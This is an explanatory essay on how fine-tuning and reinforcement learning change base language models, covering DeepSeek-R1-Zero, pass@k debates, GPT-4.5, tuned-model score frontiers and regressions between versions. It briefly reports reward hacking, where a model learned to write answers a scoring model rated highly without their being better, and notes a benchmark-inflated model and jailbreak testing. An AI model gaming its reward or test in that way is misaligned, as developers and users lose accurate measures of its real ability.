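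Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, reports that his team raised the average score of OLMoE Instruct, a small open model, from 35 to 48 while leaving most of its pretraining unchanged.

He shares the LIMA researchers' intuition but disagrees with them. He argues that a few thousand examples can greatly improve a model's scores on tests of chat quality, but that those gains don't always carry over to harder tasks. Developers seem to agree. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) notes that modern systems often train on millions of examples, compared with InstructGPT's 13,000.

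*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande and colleagues, 2023) shows why chat ratings can mislead. The researchers fine-tuned open models of up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's responses, and raters at first found the results competitive with ChatGPT. But tests of specific abilities showed that the models had closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT on tasks that the imitation data did not cover well. They had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style but not its accuracy. The researchers concluded that open developers would gain more from better base models than from more imitation.

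The same problem weakens LIMA as evidence about capability. Raters comparing two fluent responses may not notice which one is wrong, so LIMA's score of 43 percent against GPT-4 doesn't show that the two models were nearly equal in ability.

Orca is the main early counterexample to the imitation study. Microsoft's researchers prompted GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to explain their reasoning in detail, then fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter model on millions of their responses. Orca roughly matched ChatGPT on a broad range of tests, and Davidson and colleagues describe it as remarkably general. Their estimate of a tenfold gain is rough, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how much compute ChatGPT's model took. Still, the result suggests that imitation works much better with a lot of data that includes the reasoning as well as the answers. Olmo 3's heavy use of reasoning from other models is a more recent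 example.

Another reply is that fine-tuning can teach new skills. Models kept improving as researchers expanded one mathematics data set, OpenMathInstruct 2, to 14.3 million examples, which looks more like teaching than eliciting existing ability. Lambert answers that most of the improvement came from the first part of the data. He accepts that fine-tuning can teach new skills, but thinks this is much less efficient than eliciting existing ones, and that it is hard to know whether a skill is really new to a model trained on so much text. He adds that reinforcement learning on a few thousand checkable problems can beat supervised training on millions of examples.

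The evidence that tuning elicits abilities the base model already has is strong for style, format and following instructions, and weaker for difficult mathematics and programming. A follower can cheaply copy the manner of the leader's product, but matching it on hard problems requires a good base model and probably a large supply of worked reasoning.

### What tuning costs a model as a text predictor

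Tuning also makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text, the task it was pretrained for. *Information Capacity* (Yuan, Shao and Li, 2025) tested 56 open models on this task and compared several of them before and after post-training. The tuned versions did worse, and the drop was larger in recent models with more elaborate post-training.

The paper's score divides the number of bits a model saves when it compresses text, minus a constant, by the logarithm of the computation it uses per token. ByteDance's Seed-OSS, with 36 billion parameters, scores 0.17628 as a base model and 0.15995 after tuning. By the paper's formula, this means its loss rises from 2.61 to about 3.20 bits per token, and its perplexity from about 6.1 to 9.2. After adjusting for the different tokenizers, the tuned model predicts text about as well as Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which has about a twentieth of the parameters.

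In the natural-log units of OpenAI's plot, the increase is about 0.41, while OpenAI's base models improved by only 0.225 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2. The two measurements use different texts, so the comparison is loose, but it shows that a change in the tuning recipe could hide several generations of better pretraining. A fair record of base-model progress therefore has to use scores from before fine-tuning.

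A tuned model may predict text less well without having lost knowledge. Yuan and colleagues also sharpened the probabilities of a base model, Qwen3-8B-Base, making likely tokens likelier and unlikely ones less likely without changing their order. The model's first choice for every token therefore stayed the same, but its loss rose from 2.87 to 3.17 bits per token, about half of the increase in Seed-OSS. Some of the damage from tuning may be overconfidence of this kind, which would fit what happened to GPT-4's calibration.

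Yuan and colleagues attribute the larger losses in recent models to advanced reinforcement learning. That is plausible, but they compared base models with finished ones and did not test each stage of tuning separately, so supervised examples or preference tuning could have caused some of the losses.

Most users will not notice the loss, because they want an answer to a request, and a model that has become worse at continuing a random web page may be much better at giving one. The loss matters more when people rely on the model's probabilities, for example when a company's software sends only the uncertain cases to a human reviewer. It would also matter if tuning had removed a useful ability, as may have happened with InstructGPT, whose translation scores fell. Mixing pretraining text into the tuning data is one remedy.

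ByteDance released two versions of its Seed-OSS base model, one pretrained with synthetic instruction data and one without it. They predicted text almost equally well, scoring 0.17628 and 0.17633, but the one with the instruction data did better on some benchmarks. A developer can therefore make its base model more capable in ways that its loss on plain text doesn't show.

### Which of the older findings still hold

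InstructGPT's main result, that people find a tuned model far more useful than its base model, still holds. Tuning barely changed GPT-4's exam scores, but that result is a poorer guide to current models because it reflects the tuning methods of 2023, before developers used reinforcement learning to train long reasoning. Extra reinforcement learning alone raised Olmo 3.1 Think's score on competition mathematics by more than five points.

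The low compute figures for fine-tuning are also out of date. The techniques that Davidson and colleagues reviewed typically used less than 1 percent of pretraining compute, but fine-tuning took about a sixth of the total training time for the first Olmo 3 Think. A rival that wants to copy the leader's fine-tuning today may need a lot of compute for that stage as well as for pretraining.

Outsiders can no longer run the before-and-after test on many important models. OpenAI did not release the base model behind gpt-oss, its open-weight model, and Microsoft did not release the one behind Phi-4. For closed products such as GPT-6 Astra, only the developer can compare the two versions.

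## What reinforcement learning for reasoning adds to a base model

The Chinese developer DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. It then trained V3's very large base model with reinforcement learning alone, skipping the supervised examples that usually come first. DeepSeek's published results show that the resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, was far better at competition mathematics than the base model. Researchers disagree about whether this kind of training gives a model new abilities or makes it more reliable at things it could already do occasionally.

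### How the training loop works

At each training step described in *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the model receives 32 questions and writes 16 answers to each, giving its reasoning before the final answer. A program checks the answers. A correct answer receives a reward of 1 and a wrong one receives 0, with a further reward for following the required format.

The training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each answer with the others to the same question:

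advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, then, ignoring the format reward, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. The algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in correct answers more likely and those in wrong answers less likely. It also limits the size of each adjustment and penalises the model for drifting too far from a recent version of itself. The adjusted model then answers new questions. DeepSeek repeated this for 10,400 steps, generating about 5.3 million answers.

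Rare successes have a large effect. If only 1 of the 16 answers is correct, its advantage is 3.87. But if all 16 are wrong, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model therefore learns only from problems it already solves at least occasionally, which is the main reason to doubt that reinforcement learning can take it far beyond its base. However, practice on easier problems can help the model start solving harder ones, so the set of problems it can learn from may grow during training.

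R1-Zero's answers grew steadily during training, often to thousands of tokens, although it earned no reward for length. This is probably because attempts in which the model checks its work or tries a second method succeed more often on hard problems, so the algorithm makes those habits more common. Words such as "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent during training. "Wait" hardly appeared at first and became common only after step 8,000. At step 8,200 DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer to 65,536 tokens, and accuracy and length jumped, so some of the later improvement came from allowing longer answers.

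Reinforcement learning for reasoning needs a reliable way to check answers. When DeepSeek used a second model to score how helpful answers were, the scores kept rising while the trained model got worse at programming contests. The trained model had learned to write answers that scored well whether or not they were better, a problem known as reward hacking. DeepSeek therefore used only checks based on fixed rules to train R1-Zero.

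### What changed in DeepSeek-R1-Zero

On AIME 2024, a set of competition problems for strong high-school students, R1-Zero's average accuracy rose from 15.6 percent at the start of training to 77.9 percent. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised it to 86.7 percent. (*Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) gives 71.0 percent instead of 77.9, probably from an earlier version of DeepSeek's paper.) On MATH, a larger collection with five levels of difficulty, accuracy on the hardest level rose from about 55 to 90 percent. Accuracy on the three easiest levels reached 90 to 95 percent early in training and stayed there.

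DeepSeek also made DeepSeek-V3 from the same base model, using ordinary fine-tuning. For DeepSeek-R1, again from that base model, it combined reinforcement learning for reasoning with supervised examples and preference rewards, partly because R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese.

| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 39.2 | 77.9 | 79.8 |
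| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 59.1 | 75.8 | 71.5 |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 88.5 | 88.8 | 90.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 42.0 | 43.2 | 49.2 |
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 86.1 | 46.6 | 83.3 |

Reinforcement learning produced large gains on tasks where DeepSeek could check answers quickly, and small gains elsewhere. R1-Zero and V3 share a base model, but R1-Zero scored twice as high on AIME and about the same on MMLU. Guo and colleagues say R1 improved little at software repair because the tests took too long to run for large-scale reinforcement learning. R1-Zero was also poor at following instructions, which its rewards did not cover.

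R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took at most about a ninth as much compute as pretraining, and probably much less. It used 512 of Nvidia's H800 chips for about 198 hours, which would cost $202,000 at the rental price DeepSeek assumes. At 16-bit precision, the chips could have done at most about 3.6 × 10²³ operations in that time. Pretraining took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations by the usual rule of thumb, since the model uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens.

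The base model was an unusually good starting point. Its training text included a lot of mathematics and code, and some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. Guo and colleagues say the text included a significant amount of worked reasoning, so the model could already produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. Test questions may also have leaked into the training text. DeepSeek removed about six million texts that overlapped with mathematics tests, but it could not rule out reworded copies. However, R1-Zero scored 88.1 percent, against 43.2 percent for V3, on a Chinese olympiad held after the base model's training data ended, so memorised questions are unlikely to explain much of the gain.

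### The pass@k dispute

An accuracy of 15.6 percent could mean that the base model solves a few problems every time or many problems occasionally. Pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct, helps distinguish the two.

Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves the first in 20 percent of its attempts and the second in 2 percent. After reinforcement learning, the model solves the first in 90 percent and never solves the second. With one attempt per problem, the base model averages 11 percent and the trained model 45 percent. With nine attempts, the base model has an 87 percent chance of solving the first problem at least once (1 − 0.8⁹) and a 17 percent chance of solving the second (1 − 0.98⁹). Its average rises to 52 percent, while the trained model's average cannot exceed 50 percent. With 256 attempts, the base model will almost certainly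 solve both.

To estimate pass@k, researchers usually sample more than k answers and calculate how often a random group of k would include a correct one. If 2 of 10 answers are correct, 56 of the 120 possible groups of three contain no correct answer, so pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 53 percent.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used this measure to compare open models before and after reinforcement learning. For mathematics, it compared base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families with versions that other teams had already trained with reinforcement learning. Both versions received the same prompts, without solved examples, and had up to 1,024 attempts at each problem.

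With one attempt per problem, the trained models outscored the base models on all six mathematics tests, but the base models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva test, the largest base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

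Yue and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model themselves, using 2,000 competition problems, and tested it at intervals on 821 others:

| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The researchers conclude that the training makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already reach, but gradually reduces the number it can reach. Part of the reduction occurs because the trained model's answers are less varied. When the researchers sampled the trained model more randomly, to match the variety of the base model's answers, it did slightly better when given many attempts per problem but still did worse than the base model.

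The loss of coverage in the table could also come from overfitting to a small set of training problems. The loss was small until step 150, after which accuracy rose by another 16 points on the training problems but by only 3 on the new ones. On MATH500, an easier test, all six reinforcement learning algorithms that the team tried produced models that scored slightly higher than the base model at 256 attempts, with 96.4 to 97.4 percent against 96.2. The longest run produced about 460,000 answers, less than a tenth of R1-Zero's total, and Yue and colleagues say they do not know whether much more training would let a model surpass its base.

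A correct answer can also be a lucky guess. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64 percent of the time. The researchers therefore removed the problems that looked easy to guess and read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest remaining ones. The base model had answered seven of these correctly. Its reasoning was ambiguous for one, and the researchers found at least one valid solution for five of the other six.

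One solution that they print as correct shows how hard this is to judge. The base model sets up the right equation but gets 1,924 instead of 2,024 for one sum and 805 instead of 905 for another. It then subtracts one sum from the other, so the errors cancel and the final answer is correct.

Programming tests are much harder to pass by luck, and the results there were similar. Of about 50 problems the paper lists, the model solved 23 before reinforcement learning and 20 after, including one it hadn't solved before. But both programming comparisons started from models that had already been fine-tuned, so they can't show what the base models could do.

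Distillation had a different effect. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning beat its base model no matter how many attempts both were given, which suggests that it had learned to solve problems its base could not. DeepSeek also found that small models improved more from imitating R1 than from the same reinforcement learning. A follower with a weak base model may therefore gain more from training on a stronger model's reasoning, if that reasoning is available, than from copying the training method.

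### What would count as a new ability

Other experiments suggest the opposite. In the experiment with the functions f and g described earlier, models learned through reinforcement learning to combine two skills that they had practised only separately. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) also cites Sun and colleagues (2025), who found sudden breakthroughs on some problems and complete failure on others.

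It is hard to prove that a base model cannot solve a problem. A model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts on average will produce no correct answer in 1,024 attempts about 90 percent of the time. A problem that a model seems to solve only after training may therefore be one that its base model solved very rarely. A useful definition has to limit the number of attempts, as Qu suggests.

The limit should also depend on whether anyone can recognise the right answer. A programmer with a good set of tests can generate 256 programs and keep the one that passes. Someone asking for legal advice cannot pick the one sound answer out of 256, so for that person the base model lacks the ability in practice.

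Long tasks make the distinction even less clear. Suppose a task has 20 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It then completes the whole task about once in a million attempts. If reinforcement learning raises the success rate to 95 percent per step, the model completes the task 36 percent of the time. It has learned no new step, but in practice it can now do a task it could not do before.

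Shen and colleagues studied this in chess, where they could calculate the probability a model assigns to each legal move. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them on written-out lines of play, and then used reinforcement learning on puzzles. They rewarded a model only if it found every move of the solution.

On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5 percent probability into the model's top three, but it also strengthened wrong moves. This mix of effects would explain why accuracy on the first attempt rises while pass@k stays flat or falls. The base model would probably find a move with a 4 percent probability within 60 attempts, so such a move is hardly new. But a puzzle that needs three such moves in a row would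 take it about 15,600 attempts on average, far more than Yue and colleagues allowed.

The evidence fits the view that reinforcement learning works with what the base model can already produce, but can make the separate steps reliable enough to yield whole solutions that no one would have found by sampling the base model. Large losses of coverage are well documented only for fairly small models and short training runs.

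### Better answers or longer answers?

A reasoning model also writes much more than its predecessor, so a higher score may come from better reasoning per token or from more tokens. In October 2025, Toby Ord tried to separate these two effects using Epoch AI's data on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model. He assumed that Anthropic had trained it from the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, often called Claude 3.6.

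Ord plotted each model's score against the number of tokens in its answers, on a logarithmic scale. Claude 3.7's results at several answer lengths fell roughly on a straight line. He extended this line to the older model's answer length and measured how far below it the older model scored. This gap is the gain at equal length, and the rest of the improvement comes from longer answers.

| Test | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
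|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On the hardest MATH problems, the longest answers used about 30 times as many tokens as the older model's. A developer pays for reinforcement learning once, but for the extra tokens every time someone uses the model. If Ord is right, a lead in reasoning depends partly on having enough chips to serve customers.

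Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had earlier suggested that training and longer output each contributed about half of the gain. They compared the older model with Claude 3.7 with its thinking switched off. Even then, Claude 3.7 wrote about twice as much as the older model, so some of the gain they credited to training came from length. Ord's method corrects for this.

The more serious objection is that reinforcement learning teaches the model how to use a long answer. If the older model had written 30 times as much, it might have repeated itself or drifted off the subject. In that case, both the training and the extra tokens were necessary for the 28-point gain, and crediting it all to length is a matter of convention. Ord acknowledges that the training makes long reasoning productive. His split is a good guide to the running cost of the gain, but it does not show how well the model would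 do without reinforcement learning.

The data are also limited to one pair of models from one company on three tests, and the older model was a finished product whose own fine-tuning had already brought out much of its ability. The straight line can't continue forever, because no score can pass 100 percent, though Ord found that S-shaped curves still attributed the larger share of the improvement to length. The comparison doesn't cover later reasoning models, where heavier reinforcement learning may have raised the score at every length.

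### How the gains grow with compute

In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), Khatri and colleagues model the performance of a given base model as an S-shaped function of the compute used for reinforcement learning. As Shen and colleagues explain, the top of the curve is the performance the model would reach with unlimited reinforcement learning.

For example, suppose a model's ceiling is 60 percent and it has reached 30 percent. On a simple S-curve, ten times the compute might raise it to 54.5 percent, and another ten times would add only about 5 points. A forecast that extended the steep middle of the curve would be far too high. The ceiling is also hard to estimate until a run gets close to it.

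Shen and colleagues asked how pretraining changes this curve. They took chess models of four sizes, from 20 million to 680 million parameters, stopped pretraining at various points, and gave each version the same fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. This made 36 combinations. Most runs ended before the curve flattened, so the researchers fitted a straight line to each:

R = R₀ + B × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C₀)

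R is the share of puzzles solved on the first attempt, and C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning. R₀ is the value of R at a reference amount of compute, C₀, and B is the number of points gained each time the compute grows tenfold.

The loss after pretraining predicted R₀ very well. The rank correlation between the two was −0.93 with little reinforcement learning and −0.99 with the most, so models with lower loss almost always ended up with higher scores. Loss was less strongly correlated with scores measured before reinforcement learning. Testing a model before this training may therefore miss part of the benefit of a better base model, which gives some support to OpenAI's practice of judging pretraining by loss.

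The rate of improvement, B, depended mostly on how much text the model had seen. The correlation between B and the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens was 0.84, and larger models improved slightly faster than smaller ones trained on the same amount of text. A better-trained base model thus started higher and gained more from each increase in reinforcement learning.

The way the training loop works may explain this. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a group of 16 answers has only a 1.6 percent chance of containing a correct one. At a success rate of 1 percent the chance is 15 percent, and at 10 percent it is 81 percent. Better pretraining therefore makes more of the problems useful for training. *Theoretical Perspectives on Data Quality and Synergistic Effects* (Javanmard, Mirzasoleiman and Mirrokni, 2026) reaches a related conclusion through a mathematical analysis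 of a very simplified task. In that analysis, reinforcement learning works best on a large set of problems that are not too hard for the pretrained model, and balanced pretraining data can create abilities that appear only after later training. However, the analysis leaves out the sampling of answers, which is what makes success rates matter in the real loop.

The chess results also suggest that almost all of a small compute budget should go to pretraining, because a weak model gains little from reinforcement learning. For the 20-million-parameter model, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5 to 32 percent as the budget grew. For the larger models, reinforcement learning did little to raise pass@16, and more pretraining often worked better.

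The chess models were very different from a commercial assistant. They used a vocabulary of 81 tokens, every puzzle had one correct solution, and none of the models needed to know facts about the world. Shen and colleagues warn against applying their numbers to language models. However, they found the same pattern when they trained a 1-billion-parameter language model on mainly mathematical text and applied reinforcement learning to 14 versions of it, pretrained on 10 billion to 200 billion tokens. But all 14 came from a single pretraining run, in which the loss fell as the number of tokens rose, so this test can't show whether the loss or the number of tokens matters more. Nobody has published a comparable experiment on a frontier model.

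### Why neither stage has a fixed share

If a better base model gains more from the same reinforcement learning, the contributions of the two stages multiply, at least roughly. Suppose an old base model solves 5 percent of a set of hard tasks. A new base doubles that to 10 percent, and reinforcement learning triples whatever the base can do:

| | Without reinforcement learning | With reinforcement learning |
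|---|---|---|
| Old base | 5% | 15% |
| New base | 10% | 30% |

The finished product improves by 25 points, from 5 to 30 percent. As in the earlier examples, each stage's share depends on which change we add first. The new base accounts for 20 percent of the improvement if we add it first and 60 percent if we add it second.

Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, but they give the same shares in either order only if reinforcement learning multiplies every base model's score by the same factor. Doubling then accounts for 39 percent of a sixfold gain and tripling for 61 percent. If reinforcement learning instead triples the old model's score and quadruples the new one's, the final score reaches 40 percent and the shares depend on the order again.

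The table matters more to a rival than the shares do. A rival that copies the leader's reinforcement learning but still has the old base solves 15 percent of the tasks, half as many as the leader. A rival that matches the new base but lacks the training method solves 10 percent. The new base adds 5 percentage points without reinforcement learning and 15 with it, so progress in reinforcement learning makes better pretraining more valuable.

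Easy tests can give the opposite impression. Suppose the old base model scores 60 percent, either improvement alone raises the score to 90, and both together raise it to 97. Each improvement adds 30 points if it comes first but only 7 if it comes second. A rival with the leader's training method and an old base model would be 7 points behind on this test, even if it solved half as many hard tasks as the leader.

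## How far a better base model shows in the products built on it

Before customers can use a better base model, the company that built it has to fine-tune it, decide how much to spend on running it and choose who gets access. Any of these can shrink or delay the improvement customers see. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a much better base model than GPT-4o, the product it followed, yet OpenAI withdrew it from developers less than five months after releasing it.

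### GPT-4.5, a large base without reasoning training

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 as a research preview in February 2025, when it was already selling reasoning models. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) presents it as the company's largest model and credits the improvement mainly to more pretraining. Its base predicted code about as well as GPT-5.5's. OpenAI fine-tuned it with supervised examples and preference tuning but did not train it to reason at length before answering. The announcement compares it with GPT-4o and with o3-mini, a small reasoning model, at its high setting:

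| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 38.2% | 62.5% | 15.0% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond (paid freelance programming) | 23.3% | 32.6% | 10.8% |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every test. In competition mathematics it solved four times as many problems as GPT-4o, but o3-mini, a reasoning model, solved more than twice as many as GPT-4.5. On factual questions GPT-4.5 beat o3-mini and also the larger reasoning model o1, which scored 47 percent. In programming, o3-mini was far better at repairing software, but GPT-4.5 completed freelance jobs worth $186,125, about twice o3-mini's total. More pretraining had clearly improved the model's knowledge, but in mathematics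 it did not make up for the lack of reasoning training.

OpenAI also reported that GPT-4.5 answered 37.1 percent of SimpleQA questions wrongly, compared with 61.8 percent for GPT-4o. Willison called this a big improvement in *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5*. For both models, the right and wrong answers add up to almost 100 percent, so neither often declined to answer. GPT-4.5 made fewer errors because it had learned more facts, and it was no more likely to decline when it lacked the answer. o1 answered 44 percent wrongly and, by the same sum, declined about 9 percent.

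Testers preferred GPT-4.5 to GPT-4o on 57 to 63 percent of queries, depending on the type. Those are odds of at most 1.7 to 1, compared with the 5.7 to 1 that fine-tuning had given InstructGPT over plain GPT-3. GPT-4o was already a well-tuned assistant, so a better base model had less room to improve on it in ordinary conversation.

OpenAI charged developers $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens for GPT-4.5, 30 and 15 times the price of GPT-4o. The company said in its announcement that GPT-4.5 was not a replacement for GPT-4o and that it might not keep offering the model to developers. AI Stats, a site that tracks models, gives the model's withdrawal date as 14 July 2025. According to Neowin's *OpenAI announces GPT-4.5, its largest and most knowledgeable model yet*, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 62.3 percent on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified,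 against 38 percent for GPT-4.5.

GPT-4.5's better base may be worth more than the released model showed. OpenAI expected models like GPT-4.5 to become a stronger foundation for reasoning, and *OpenAI’s GPT-4.5 Goes Big* noted the company's hint that it might build a reasoning model on GPT-4.5. Nobody outside OpenAI has seen how well this base would do with the training that o3-mini received. If Epoch AI is right that OpenAI lacked the time to apply its new methods to such a large model before GPT-5, much of the base model's improvement went unused.

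### What the best tuned models achieve

It takes more than one product to show how much of a base model's improvement usually survives fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues, whose curves of test scores against pretraining compute were discussed earlier, have data on thousands of open models. Many of these models share a base, because anyone can download an open base model and fine-tune it. Meta's Llama 3 8B alone accounts for 633 entries in the main data set.

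For each amount of pretraining compute, the researchers estimated the score that 98 percent of tuned models fall below. They avoided the single best score because it may come from a model trained on the test questions. One tuned version of Llama 3.2 1B, with "Benchmaxx" in its name, scored 48 percent on the hardest level of MATH, while the next best model with the same base scored 8 percent.

To fit the boundary, they penalised errors unequally. If r is a model's score minus the value of the curve, the penalty is, apart from some smoothing,

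penalty = max(0.98 r, −0.02 r)

A model one point above the curve therefore counts 49 times as much as a model one point below it. The fit settles where about 2 percent of models lie above the curve, because 2 × 0.98 equals 98 × 0.02. The curve itself is S-shaped:

boundary = y₀ + L / (1 + e^−(a + b log₁₀ C))

C is the pretraining compute, y₀ is the score at very low compute, and L is the most that extra compute can add. The constants a and b set where the curve rises and how steeply. For 10²⁴ operations, the boundary is 83 percent on IFEval (a test of following instructions), 54 percent on the hardest MATH problems, and 56 percent on MMLU-Pro (a harder version of the MMLU exam).

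Zhang and colleagues then compared the boundary with the scores of the untuned base models. A base model trained with more compute often scored lower than one trained with less. After fine-tuning, the best scores rose much more steadily with compute. A low score before fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that a base model is poor, since the model may have the ability but fail to use it in the format the test requires.

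Some of this contrast comes from the method. The fit does not allow b to be negative, so the boundary can never fall as compute rises. A boundary based on hundreds of tuned models will also be smoother than the scores of individual base models, even if fine-tuning does nothing to bring out hidden ability. Compute is also only part of the explanation. On models released later, a flat line that ignored compute had an average penalty only about a quarter higher than the S-curve's, although much of both penalties came from weak models far below the line.

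How directly a better base model improves the product built on it depends on the task. On MMLU-Pro, which relies heavily on knowledge, untuned models were already close to the boundary. On MATH and IFEval they were far below it, and fine-tuning produced its largest gains there. GPT-4.5's results fit this pattern. Its knowledge showed in the product without any reasoning training, but in mathematics it remained far behind a small model that had been trained to reason.

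Apart from the rise in mathematics described earlier, the boundary moved noticeably only on IFEval, and only in the earliest comparison. When the researchers tested another 2,400 open models released between April 2024 and March 2026, the improvement in mathematics appeared mainly among base models trained with a lot of compute.

A separate fit based on model size only appears to contradict this, because a model with few parameters can still take a lot of compute to train. In that fit, the best mathematics score for a model with 13 billion parameters rises from 3 percent at the start of the period to 94 percent at the end. On MMLU-Pro, the best score for that size rises only from 15 to 52 percent, and larger models keep a clear advantage. Training a 13-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, twice as many as Chinchilla needed with 70 billion parameters.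 A small model can be good at mathematics because it has trained on far more text than older models of its size.

Leaked test questions could also explain rising mathematics scores. Zhang and colleagues checked for this in leading commercial models by testing whether those released after the AIME 2025 competition did better on its problems than their scores on an older mathematics test would predict. These models did slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.15, with 90 models).

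The boundary is best read as a measure of a developer's potential lead, because it describes what the most successful 2 percent of fine-tuning efforts achieved. A particular product may be well below it. A rival with a weaker base model can beat that product by fine-tuning better, especially in mathematics, but will find it harder to catch up in knowledge.

### Repeating the fine-tuning on a new base

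A developer can't normally transfer its old fine-tuning to a new base model. Fine-tuning adjusts particular parameters, and in a network pretrained from a new random start, the parameters in the same positions do different things. If the new network is a different size, many of the old positions have no counterpart.

The developer can keep its requests, problems and checking programs, but some of these lose their value. In reinforcement learning for reasoning, a group of answers to a problem teaches the model something only if some are right and some are wrong. If the old base solves a problem half the time, nearly every group of 16 answers is mixed. If the new base solves it 98 percent of the time, all 16 answers are right in 72 percent of groups, so only 28 percent of groups are useful. A better base needs harder problems, which someone has to write and check. Responses written to train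 an older model may also be worse than what the new one could produce. OpenAI says that for GPT-4.5 it developed new techniques for training a large model on data derived from smaller ones.

When the new base is a close relative of the old one, there is a shortcut. Lin and colleagues described it in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer* (2025). They subtracted the parameters of an old base model from those of its tuned version and added the difference to a newer base:

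new tuned model = new base + (old tuned model − old base)

A developer can transfer fine-tuning from an older base model to a newer one without further training. Transferring Llama 3.0 8B's fine-tuning to Llama 3.1 8B raised the newer base's GPQA score by 10.7 percentage points, to slightly above that of Meta's own fine-tuned version. In controlled experiments, the method worked best when the two bases were linearly connected, meaning that a model with parameters anywhere on the straight line between them still works well. Checkpoints from the same training run often meet this condition, but models pretrained from separate random starts usually do not.

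The shortcut is therefore more promising after mid-training than after a new pretraining run. If OpenAI made GPT-5.3's base by mid-training an older one, it could in principle have carried over part of the fine-tuning and released the product sooner. However, the published results come from small open models, and no developer has said it uses the method for a leading product.

### Losses between versions

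Repeating or changing the fine-tuning can make a product worse at something its predecessor did well. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou made the best-known early claim of this kind in July 2023, in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* They gave the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Accuracy in judging whether each of 500 numbers was prime fell from 97.6 to 2.4 percent, and the share of programs that ran without editing fell from 52 to 10 percent.

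The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied that the study had measured behaviour, not capability. All 500 numbers were prime, so a model that switched from habitually answering "yes" to answering "no" would fall from a nearly perfect score to nearly zero without losing any skill in arithmetic. Many of the June programs failed only because the model put formatting marks around the code and the test did not remove them. Chen and colleagues later added numbers that were not prime and found that accuracy still fell, from 84 to 51 percent, but even that could reflect a change in how the model responded to one prompt.

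The distinction between behaviour and capability matters for forecasting because a developer can often restore a lost behaviour with a little fine-tuning. A company whose software relied on the March version had a problem whether the model had lost a behaviour or a capability.

Developers themselves now report some cases where a new model does worse than its predecessor. In a test using jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 Instant did worse than GPT-5.1 Instant, while the reasoning version of GPT-5.2 did better than its predecessor. OpenAI attributed some of the apparent failures to mistakes by the grading program, and the rest to a real decline on some requests for help with illegal activity.

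A new model can also score lower on one test while scoring higher on most others. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on three programming tests in September 2026. Astra's average was 7 points higher, and on Terminal-Bench, which sets tasks on a computer's command line, it scored 56 percent against Sol's 37. But on DeepSWE, another programming test, Astra scored 68 percent against Sol's 72, though that gap may be partly chance. The average alone doesn't show this drop, and version 2.1 of the average no longer includes DeepSWE, according to Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology*.

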